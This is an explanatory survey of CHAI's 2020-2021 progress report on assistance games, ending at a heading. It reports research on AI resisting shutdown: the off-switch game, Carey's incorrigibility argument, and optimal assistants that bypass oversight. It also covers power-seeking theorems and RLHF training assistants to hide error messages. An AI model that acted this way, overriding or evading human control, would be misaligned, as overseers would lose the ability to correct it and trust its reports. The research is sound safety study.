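# The Center for Human-Compatible AI's Progress Report on July 2020 to December 2021

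## What the report is and which open questions it inherited from 2020

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, founded it in 2016 and directs it. CHAI's stated mission is to reorient AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which stay under human control even when they make better decisions than people do. Donations fund most of its work.

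CHAI's account of 2021 is Russell's *Progress Report* (2022), a 17-page document with "April 2022" on its cover. Its part on new work is headed "July 2020 - December 2021". The report names the 2020 edition as the previous one, and Russell's *Progress Report* of May 2023 continues from "the April 2022 CHAI progress report", which leaves no room for a separate edition on 2021. The reports do not keep strictly to their stated periods. Russell's *Progress Report* of September 2020 came out after the new period had begun. In the 2022 report, the list of Russell's talks opens with a lecture from May 2020, and one staff entry mentions an appointment in August 2022, four months after the cover date. January to April 2022 falls outside the stated periods of both the 2022 and 2023 reports.

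According to the report, CHAI researchers published 54 papers, 13 podcast episodes and 5 newsletters in those 18 months. Six students completed PhDs, and eight affiliate faculty joined. Russell gave 29 invited talks, and the centre advised on draft AI regulations in the EU and the US. Some of the figures are approximate. The summary lists six employers for the six new PhDs, including Oregon State University, but the Oregon State entry is about Karthika Mohan, who had finished a postdoc. The eight "affiliate faculty" include the writer Brian Christian.

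The paper count matters more, because readers could mistake it for a measure of progress on CHAI's own programme. The publication list includes work by a wide range of affiliates, sorts papers mostly by conference, and gives titles without descriptions. One entry, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, presents the test of language models usually called MMLU, which has little to do with how a machine should act when it is unsure what people want. A paper on offline reinforcement learning appears twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. What the 54 papers added depends on the problems CHAI had set itself, which come from its view of what is wrong with how engineers normally build AI.

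### The standard model, the new model and the assistance game

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a designer gives the machine a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it as if it were complete and correct. His example is the software that chooses what social media users see to maximise "engagement". He blames such objectives for a movement towards extremes that has eroded civility, but the report cites no study for this claim.

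The new model rests on three principles: the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, the machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is, and human behaviour is its evidence. Russell describes this model as strictly more general than the standard model. The standard model is the special case in which the machine puts all its probability on a single objective.

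The mathematical form of the idea is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Inverse* reinforcement learning means working out from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. In an example of the cooperative version from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a human and a robot cook together. Only the human knows which recipe she wants, and both score 1 if they prepare it.

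*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the general definition. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state once both have acted. It also has a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a parameter that stands for what the human wants. Play starts with a random draw of the first state and θ from a prior, a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with a discount on later ones.

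Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without either motive being programmed in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human maximized only the value of her own items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer only that θ exceeds one half and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that expects to be taught can infer that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51. Ordinary inverse reinforcement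 learning misses this gain because it assumes that people act as if no machine were watching.

The same paper shows that the robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities over θ to act optimally. Researchers can therefore recast the two-player problem as a single-agent one. This version is exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two players with private information, though it can still be very hard.

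The definition was still in use in 2026, when *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gave both players the same prior and hid the objective only from the robot. The common prior is one of the definition's weak points. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes it in a worked example but lists it as unlikely to hold in real applications.

### The off-switch example

CHAI's best-known argument for the new model concerns shutdown. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that is uncertain about its objective would leave its off switch working. The robot in their game can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits,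 the human either lets the action go ahead or presses the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the robot does not know which. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring therefore gains 4 for both of them, because the robot and the human share the same payoff.

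But people make mistakes. Suppose the human blocks a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability. Waiting for her decision is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. By the robot's calculation, this is better than the 2 it expects without consulting her only if e is below 0.4.

The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. Let p be the probability it assigns to the action being good, with p at least one half. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so the robot waits only when e is below 1 − p, the probability it assigns to the action being harmful. At p = 0.95 it will override anyone who errs more than one time in twenty. At p = 1 it will override anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot is certain what the human wants, waiting is optimal only if she is perfectly rational.

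A flat error rate is cruder than the model Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used, in which people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

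Russell concedes in the 2020 report that the weak point is the prior. A machine with a misspecified prior may come to believe, wrongly, that it already knows human preferences perfectly, and it can then still resist shutdown. The April 2022 report keeps the statement that machines built on the new model "allow themselves to be switched off" but omits this concession. A footnote refers readers to the 2020 report for the numbered outputs.

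Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had analyzed the problem using a game in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action brings either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine then chooses the risky action whatever θ is and whatever the human tells it. The result is −50 one time in twenty, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since the human can never win more than 2, she loses on average whatever her strategy. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the command. Hard-wiring obedience raises the value of the game to 0.9, but only as long as the machine cannot avoid situations in which the human can give the command.

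Carey's objection concerns the purpose of an off switch, which is to stop a machine when everything else has failed. The machine's incentive to respect the switch comes from a component that may itself have failed. Carey stipulates the errors in his example, so it does not estimate how often real systems would go wrong in this way. It shows that the off-switch result gives no protection against a mistake in the machine's basic assumptions.

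In a later CHAI paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that even an assistant with a correct prior can do best by sometimes bypassing human oversight when each side sees only part of the situation. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), and old code fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, her best reply is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The optimal assistant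 therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information makes the optimal assistant defer less.

### The questions of 2020

The main text of the 2020 report ends with "Future plans". Russell begins it by saying that the standard model rests on decades of established theorems, while assistance games have hardly any. He then asks seven questions about the basic theory of assistance games (1 to 7 below) and sets out broader lines of work (8 to 13).

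1. Is there a general separation principle for assistance games in which the players see only part of the world? In ordinary control problems, such a principle lets engineers design perception, the tracking of the world's state and decision-making as separate components without losing optimality.
2. If there is, do improvements in perception and state-tracking always help?
3. Can researchers design assistance agents that are "model-free", meaning that they learn directly which actions work without building a model of their environment?
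4. What behaviour can an agent show under the new model that it could not show under the standard one?
5. Does the theory of bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that limited hardware can run, extend to assistance games? And how should a machine act when it is much less capable than the human, about as capable, or much more capable?
6. Can some universal prior over preferences protect against misspecification, can a computer use it in practice, and does a strong prior buy usefulness at the cost of safety?
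7. When is it better for a machine to learn preferences than to imitate behaviour?
8. Embedded agency: what theory fits a machine whose own computation is part of the world it acts on, so that it can tamper with its own reward signal and outside events can alter its reasoning?
9. Cooperation among many AI systems: how can machines from different makers, perhaps serving different people, work together without prior arrangement?
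10. Making the new model practical: can researchers rebuild search, planning and reinforcement learning for uncertain objectives, and show that the result makes better products?
11. Aggregating many people's preferences: how should a machine compare one person's interests with another's, handle decisions that change the size of the population, or treat altruistic and sadistic wishes?
12. Modelling real humans: what should replace the usual model of noisy choice, which ignores the fact that people are more accurate when a decision is easy?
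13. Preferences that change: how can a designer keep a machine from altering what people want so that they become easier to satisfy?

The same section calls for formal models of the social setting around an algorithm, for instance a classifier whose decisions shape the data it later receives.

The questions need different kinds of answers, and most of the first seven call for theorems. Question 6 concerns the difficulty that Carey had raised. Russell gave the most weight to question 7, which he said points to "a gaping hole at the center of AI research": nobody has a solid theory of why a machine should know things, reason and plan when it could simply learn a rule that turns its past inputs into actions. Question 10 has a practical test, since Russell thought the wider field was unlikely to give up the standard model until it saw convincing evidence that the new one could replace it.

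Question 13 concerns the definition of the game itself. In the original version θ never changes, so the mathematics cannot describe a machine that manipulates people's wishes. More recent theory has only partly relaxed this assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences differ from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. It therefore allows for people changing their minds, but not for a machine influencing their preferences during play.

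### What the report repeats and what it leaves out

CHAI presented its 2020 report as a selection of its most important research since the centre began. That report describes fourteen outputs or groups of papers, mostly in a paragraph each, but the April 2022 report has no such descriptions. Its overview of the research programme (pages 3 to 5) repeats the 2020 text almost word for word. The introduction still refers to CHAI's "first four years", although the centre dates from 2016. The staff figures are also unchanged: 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty and a staff of 5, even though page 6 adds eight affiliates.

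Because of this repetition, the report lacks a research agenda. It twice refers readers to a "Future Plans" section, once for the open problems of the new model and once for work on several AI systems at a time, but no such section appears in the table of contents or the document. The thirteen questions above are therefore the latest full statement of CHAI's open problems that the report can refer to.

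The report states one research priority directly. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions relevant to existential risk, had drawn CHAI's attention to dangers from unanalysed interactions among independent AI systems. Russell writes that this topic, which corresponds to question 9, "will form a significant part of the future research agenda of CHAI". The same sentence appears in the 2020 report. The report does not say which of its papers, if any, CHAI regarded as progress on the other twelve questions.

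## Theory: assistance, reward and cooperation

### Asking and acting in one process

Machines that learn what people want usually work in two stages. They first infer a reward function from human choices or demonstrations, which is called reward learning, and then act to maximise that function. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued that assistance games are a better approach. According to Garber and colleagues' summary, assistance combines reward learning and the choice of actions in a single policy, from which behaviour such as teaching and active learning emerges by itself.

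Reward learning followed by action is a restricted case of assistance. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In the paper's version of the game, the human watches pairs of attempts by the machine and can only pick the better one in each pair. The machine estimates the reward function from her picks and maximises the estimate. Without these limits, the players can still do all of this and more, so the best result they can achieve is never worse than under them.

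A machine that can mix learning and acting can do much better than one that must finish learning before it acts. Suppose a person wants a document either printed or emailed, and the machine assigns equal probability to each. She is in a meeting for the next hour, and formatting the document takes an hour either way. The right delivery scores 10, the wrong one scores 0, and each hour of delay subtracts 3. A machine that must learn first waits for her answer and then formats the document, which yields 10 − 6 = 4. One that never asks formats it and guesses, for an average of 5 − 3 = 2. One that can mix learning and acting formats it during the meeting and asks afterwards, which yields 10 − 3 = 7.

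In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a remote computer that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment gives −0.5 on average, so she should skip it and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and averages 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures. RLHF can instead train an assistant to hide error messages, because hiding them may earn better ratings.

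### When neither side sees everything

The first two questions of 2020 were about assistance games in which the players see only part of the world. The first was whether perception and decision-making can be designed separately, and the second was whether better perception always helps. The theory relevant to these questions came after the April 2022 report.

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever keep information from her, and find that sometimes it must. In one example, a person chooses from a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which of them suit her computer. The assistant cannot send messages but can remove entries from the list, and its best policy is to remove the versions that will not work. Taken alone, each removal destroys information, but a person who knows the policy can read the shortened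 list as a list of compatible versions. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference when the human takes the assistant's whole policy into account. They also prove that the assistant never needs to remove anything if it can freely tell her everything it knows.

These results assume that the human plays her part perfectly. Suppose instead that she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. She must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She would learn which setting is better and by how much from a long manual page, but only which is better from a short summary. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0, and under a standard model of human error she averages about 3.93. With the manual page she averages about 3.86, because she sometimes gets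 the choice between 1 and 0 wrong, so the assistant does better to show her the summary.

Whether better perception helps therefore depends on the human. In the off-switch games of Garber and colleagues, giving either player more information never lowers the payoff from the best joint play, but it can lower the payoff if the human ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to consult her. Both results suggest why the separation principle that Russell asked for would be hard to find. What the assistant should reveal depends on how the human will use it, so a designer cannot settle the flow of information before the decisions.

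Emmons and colleagues also note that no efficient method can find the best policies for every partially observable assistance game. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a simpler repeated game. In each round, only the human sees what she currently wants. She acts, and the assistant responds. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm too, which is a demanding condition.

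### Reading behaviour as a choice

An assistant also needs a rule for turning what people do into evidence about what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one rule for every kind of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A "grounding" function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, whose value the reward function r can then measure. In the simple case where each option corresponds to one behaviour, the probability that the person chooses c is

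P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this formula to update its beliefs about r.

The kinds of feedback differ only in C and ψ. When a person compares two robot movements, C contains those two. When she demonstrates a task, C contains every movement she could have demonstrated. When she switches the robot off, she chooses between "off" and doing nothing. "Off" stands for the movement so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can therefore learn from a shutdown that its plan was bad. Jeon and colleagues warn that for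 demonstrations and many other kinds of feedback, nobody observes C, so the robot has to assume what it contains.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the set of options a person chose from. In their opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she has not noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that she values the flashy packet at 1 and the plain one at 0, or the reverse. With β = 2, the robot becomes 88% confident that she likes flashy packaging if it assumes she saw both packets, but correctly stays at 50% if it knows she saw only one.

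Freedman and colleagues measured the damage by simulating a robot that learned from demonstrated routes across four grids with patches of lava. They drew the human's real options and the robot's assumed options at random, then calculated how much true reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real options. The typical loss was zero, since the error often did not change the robot's best route. The average loss was close to zero when both sets included the best route. When only the robot's set included it, the average was 0.23 if that set covered all the human's options, and 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, if the human had options that the robot did not know about.

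In that last situation, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person can take only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If every alternative the robot considers is shorter and has even less lava, her choice looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that she prefers longer routes with more lava.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that errors about the set cancel out on average when the person makes the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one. Swapping the two sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. Real errors need not be so balanced, and they call their own random sets unrealistic. They suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set. But the assumed set is already too large in the peanut example and in their test of a realistic bias, in which a person considers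 only routes that end at the goal. The small error in that test led to a loss of 0.67 for the robot.

Such failures make it tempting to copy what people do without asking why, which is the choice behind question 7. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning: A Tale of Pessimism* (2021), by Rashidinejad and colleagues, addresses part of that question with an algorithm that learns from a fixed record of past actions and their rewards. The algorithm lowers its estimate of any action with few examples in the record. If an expert produced the record, it mostly copies the expert. If the record covers many different actions, it can do better than the person who produced it. With N examples from a near-expert, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, compared with the usual 1/√N, so four times the data cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. The designer does not need to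 know in advance which kind of record the machine has. Because the record already contains the rewards, the result does not settle when a machine should infer unknown preferences from behaviour.

### Fixed objectives and power

Part of the case for assistance games is that a machine with a fixed objective will usually resist shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as roughly the best reward an agent can obtain from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

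A smaller example than the paper's shows the argument. An agent can go left, where it is switched off in state A forever, or right, where it can settle permanently in either B or C. Only the long-run average reward counts. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two give A the reward of 3 and make going left optimal, and the other four make going right optimal.

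The general proof pairs up the cases instead of listing them. If an assignment of rewards makes A best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right best. Each assignment that favours left is therefore matched with a different one that favours right, so left can never be best in more cases than right. C adds further cases in which right is best. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 at A and 2/3 at the junction between B and C, where it can choose the larger of two such numbers. With a thousand places to settle on the right, being switched off would be optimal in only one case out of 1,001. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final state and staying alive leaves thousands open.

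The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes, and it doesn't give the probability that a trained system will seek power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings. "Most" means at least half of the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to states, with every reassignment counted equally. Turner and colleagues also note that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them this way, but that avoiding the harmful ones may be hard. The theorem also doesn't establish that a power-seeking agent would take power from anyone else.

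The tendency has exceptions even among optimal policies. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that an action leading to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one environment, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but with random rewards the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. This can happen because power measures how much an agent could gain on average, while the probability of being optimal measures only how often an action is best.

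### Several machines

A machine that serves its user well can still do harm in combination with others. Critch and Krueger's survey *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* classifies 29 research directions by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems carry it out. Twelve involve one person and one system, as in the basic assistance game. The other 17 involve several people, several systems or both. The risks in the survey include uncoordinated development and races that make developers careless about safety, neither of which a model of one person and one machine can represent. Critch and Krueger say they do not argue for any ranking of the directions. CHAI itself decided to prioritize interactions among AI systems.

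In *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games* (2021), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues studied the simplest case, a team of identical machines with the same goal. They proved that if all the machines use the same strategy, and no small change to that shared strategy improves the result, then no single machine can improve it by acting differently, however large the change. This is because if one machine could improve the result by switching strategies, all of them could improve it by moving slightly in the same direction. Engineers who train a team by making small improvements to one shared program, until no more can be found, are therefore guaranteed that changing one machine's behavior alone would not improve the result.

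The guarantee does not cover changes that several machines make together. Suppose two robots succeed only if they go through different doors. If they run the same program and cannot tell themselves apart, their best strategy is for each to toss a coin, which works half the time. Neither robot can improve on this by changing its strategy alone, but they would succeed every time if one always went left and the other right.

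Cooperation is harder for machines from different makers, because they haven't been trained together. This is called zero-shot coordination. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers. They are rewarded only if they pull the same one, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with copies of itself settles on one of the nine at random, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine. Other-play avoids this by training agents to cope with a random relabelling of equivalent options. The agents then can't tell the nine levers apart, so both choose the tenth.

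Other-play's inventors had argued informally that it was optimal. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it is not, because several incompatible policies can be equally good by its standard. Suppose two agents choose between two identical levers in each of two rounds and happen to match in the first. They will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch, however the levers are labeled, but an agent trained to repeat will fail with one trained to switch. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw may explain why separately trained other-play agents scored 8 points lower together in the card game Hanabi than agents trained as a pair.

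They repaired the method with a rule for breaking such ties and proved that the new version is optimal. They then rejected this formulation of the problem, because a tie-breaking rule is an arbitrary convention that the agents share in advance, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without one. Their alternative lets designers agree on the general idea of a learning method but not on code, parameters or random seeds. It has no formal definition yet, so the paper's main contribution to question 9 is a better statement of the problem.

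### Several people

A single human who shares a reward with the machine has every reason to be honest with it, but when there are several humans, each may gain by misleading it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues studied this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), where one robot serves people with different preferences. Theorems from voting theory apply to such games. According to the best known of them, a rule that makes no use of chance, can select any of three or more outcomes, and never rewards a false report must let one person decide everything.

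Fickinger and colleagues tried to discourage lying by having people receive the options they choose. In their game, people first show what they like through these choices, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Suppose a person values three options at 10, 8 and 0. She expects the robot to settle on the third to please the others if she chooses honestly, but on the second if she pretends to prefer it. She loses 2 with each false choice and gains 8 with each later round of the second option. After five false choices she has lost 10, so lying benefits her only if the robot then acts for at least two rounds. The loss is therefore the weakest deterrent when the robot will act on people's behalf for a long time. Maximising the sum of payoffs also assumes that the robot can compare one person's gains with another's, which is one of the difficulties in question 11.

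### Two objections to the framework

Assistance games assume that the human has a definite objective, even if she cannot state it, but many people do not seem to have one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing incomplete preferences, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Marklund and colleagues describe a related problem with reward functions in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. These functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A machine that maximises such a mixture can keep pursuing the means after they stop serving the end.

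The best reply is that the framework can relax the assumption by degrees. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the human learns which options she likes by trying them. In simulations, a robot that modelled her learning improved the results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested, while one that assumed she already knew what she liked could leave her worse off than having no robot. This only partly relaxes the assumption, because each option still has a true value for her to discover. Preferences that shift in response to earlier rounds are harder still, and Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues prove basic limits on learning to assist in that case. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the reward function and trains the machine to increase people's influence over what happens next. This avoids the assumption, though people do not always want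 more influence.

A second objection is that the machine's deference is temporary. The off-switch argument works because the human knows something the machine does not. Garber and colleagues prove that when the human's observations add nothing to the machine's own, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the machine never waits for her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a machine with another source for what the human knows may even prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and only then decide.

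Defenders can answer that when a person makes mistakes, a machine that knows her underlying preferences can serve her better by acting on them than by following every order. *The Veto Variable* cites earlier work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for this point. The answer is correct within the game, but it fails in the case Carey raised, where the machine is wrong about what she wants. It also assumes a machine that is already trying to satisfy human preferences, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem.

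Some later theory therefore treats acceptance of human control as a separate requirement. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that responding to human control and benefiting humans are logically independent, so a machine can obey every command and still produce bad results, or do good on average while ignoring the switch.

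## Experiments: learning from people, robustness and network structure

Most theorems about assistance assume that players act optimally or that a model of human behaviour is roughly right. The experimental papers in CHAI's report deal with trained systems, which often fall well short of these assumptions. Five of these papers, from 2020 and 2021, used small simulated worlds or image classifiers, and later work has extended most of their methods. The first large test of assistance games themselves came only in 2025.

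### Checking a learned reward function

Reward learning can produce the wrong reward function. The usual check is to train an agent on the learned function and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why this check can mislead. The agent may do badly with the right function because its training failed, or do well with a wrong one. If a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst and the learned function ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The error shows only when A is out of reach and the agent picks C.

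Their alternative, the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions without training an agent. The first step removes "shaping", a kind of difference that cannot change the best policy. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a long run these additions cancel, except for a constant that depends only on the starting state. EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

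C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over random states S and S′ and random actions A. Two functions that differ only by shaping have the same C. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of moves and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Correlation ignores scale, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy either.

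Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, and consider three reward functions. "Presence" gives 1 whenever the robot ends a step in the kitchen. "Entry" gives 2 for entering the kitchen and −2 for leaving it. "Pacing" gives 1 for every change of room.

| Move | Presence | Entry | Pacing | C(Presence) | C(Entry) | C(Pacing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
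| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under Entry, for example, a random move from the hall has an average reward of 1, one from the kitchen has an average reward of −1, and the overall average is 0. The corrected reward for going from hall to kitchen is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. Under both Presence and Entry, it is best to go to the kitchen and stay there. Their raw rewards have a correlation of only 0.71, but their corrected rewards are identical, so their distance is 0. Presence and Pacing have a correlation of 0 and a distance of 0.71.

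Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between two reward functions limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one when the other is the true one. The limit holds even if the environment changes, provided the chosen moves cover what the optimal agents would do. They tested the prediction in a maze where an agent had to get around a wall. Two methods, one trained on reward labels and one on comparisons between attempts, learned functions at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one. Two versions of a method that infers rewards from demonstrations learned functions at distances of 0.57 and 0.78. The researchers then moved the wall and trained new agents on each function. Agents trained on the two closer functions scored −6.3 and −5.0, about as well as agents trained on the true function (−6.6), while those trained on the two more distant functions scored −22.7 and −29.0.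 The distance separated the functions that worked from those that did not, but it ranked the two good ones in the wrong order.

The demonstration-based method trains an agent alongside the reward function. In the original maze, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward function, but new agents trained on the finished functions did very badly. This bears on the choice between imitating people and inferring what they want, because the method had learned to copy the demonstrator without learning a reward function that could train another agent.

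The EPIC distance between two reward functions depends on the moves used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues designed a misleading reward function called Mirage, which matches the true function except for a larger reward at a remote spot. With moves from a randomly acting agent, Mirage's distance from the true function was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned function, yet agents trained on Mirage scored about −30. Adding an expert's moves to the random ones raised the distance to 0.40. EPIC also needs a true reward function for comparison, which designers rarely have outside benchmarks. *STARC* (2023) has since placed EPIC in a general framework for such distances. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used EPIC to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

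### Copying demonstrations in a changed scene

An imitator has to work out from a demonstration in one setting what would count as doing the same thing in another. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) measures how well imitators do this. In its eight tasks, a simulated robot drives around a flat workspace, usually pushing coloured blocks, for instance to line them up or sort them by colour. Each task comes with ten human demonstrations, all from the same starting scene. Most test scenes change only one feature of that scene. A robot that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect demonstrator scores 1.

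They tested two main methods. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action from an image. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to tell the imitator from the demonstrator, and rewards the imitator for fooling it. Their average scores were:

| Test scene | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
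| Objects slightly moved | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Objects in new positions | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The tasks differed widely in difficulty, so these averages are rough. In one task the robot failed by driving a similar forward arc wherever it started, and in others it froze in front of a block of an unfamiliar colour. Shifting and rotating the training images helped behavioural cloning with small displacements but hardly at all with new layouts. When the researchers trained on all eight tasks together, behavioural cloning still scored 0.14 on new layouts, and GAIL fell to 0.37 even in the original scene.

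This does not show that inferring a reward function would have worked better. Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, an older method that does infer one, and could not get it to perform well on most tasks. They point out that the machine in an assistance game can ask what an ambiguous demonstration meant, which an imitator cannot do. No study directly compared an imitating assistant with one trained in an assistance game until the Minecraft study of 2025.

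### Unit tests for a kitchen partner

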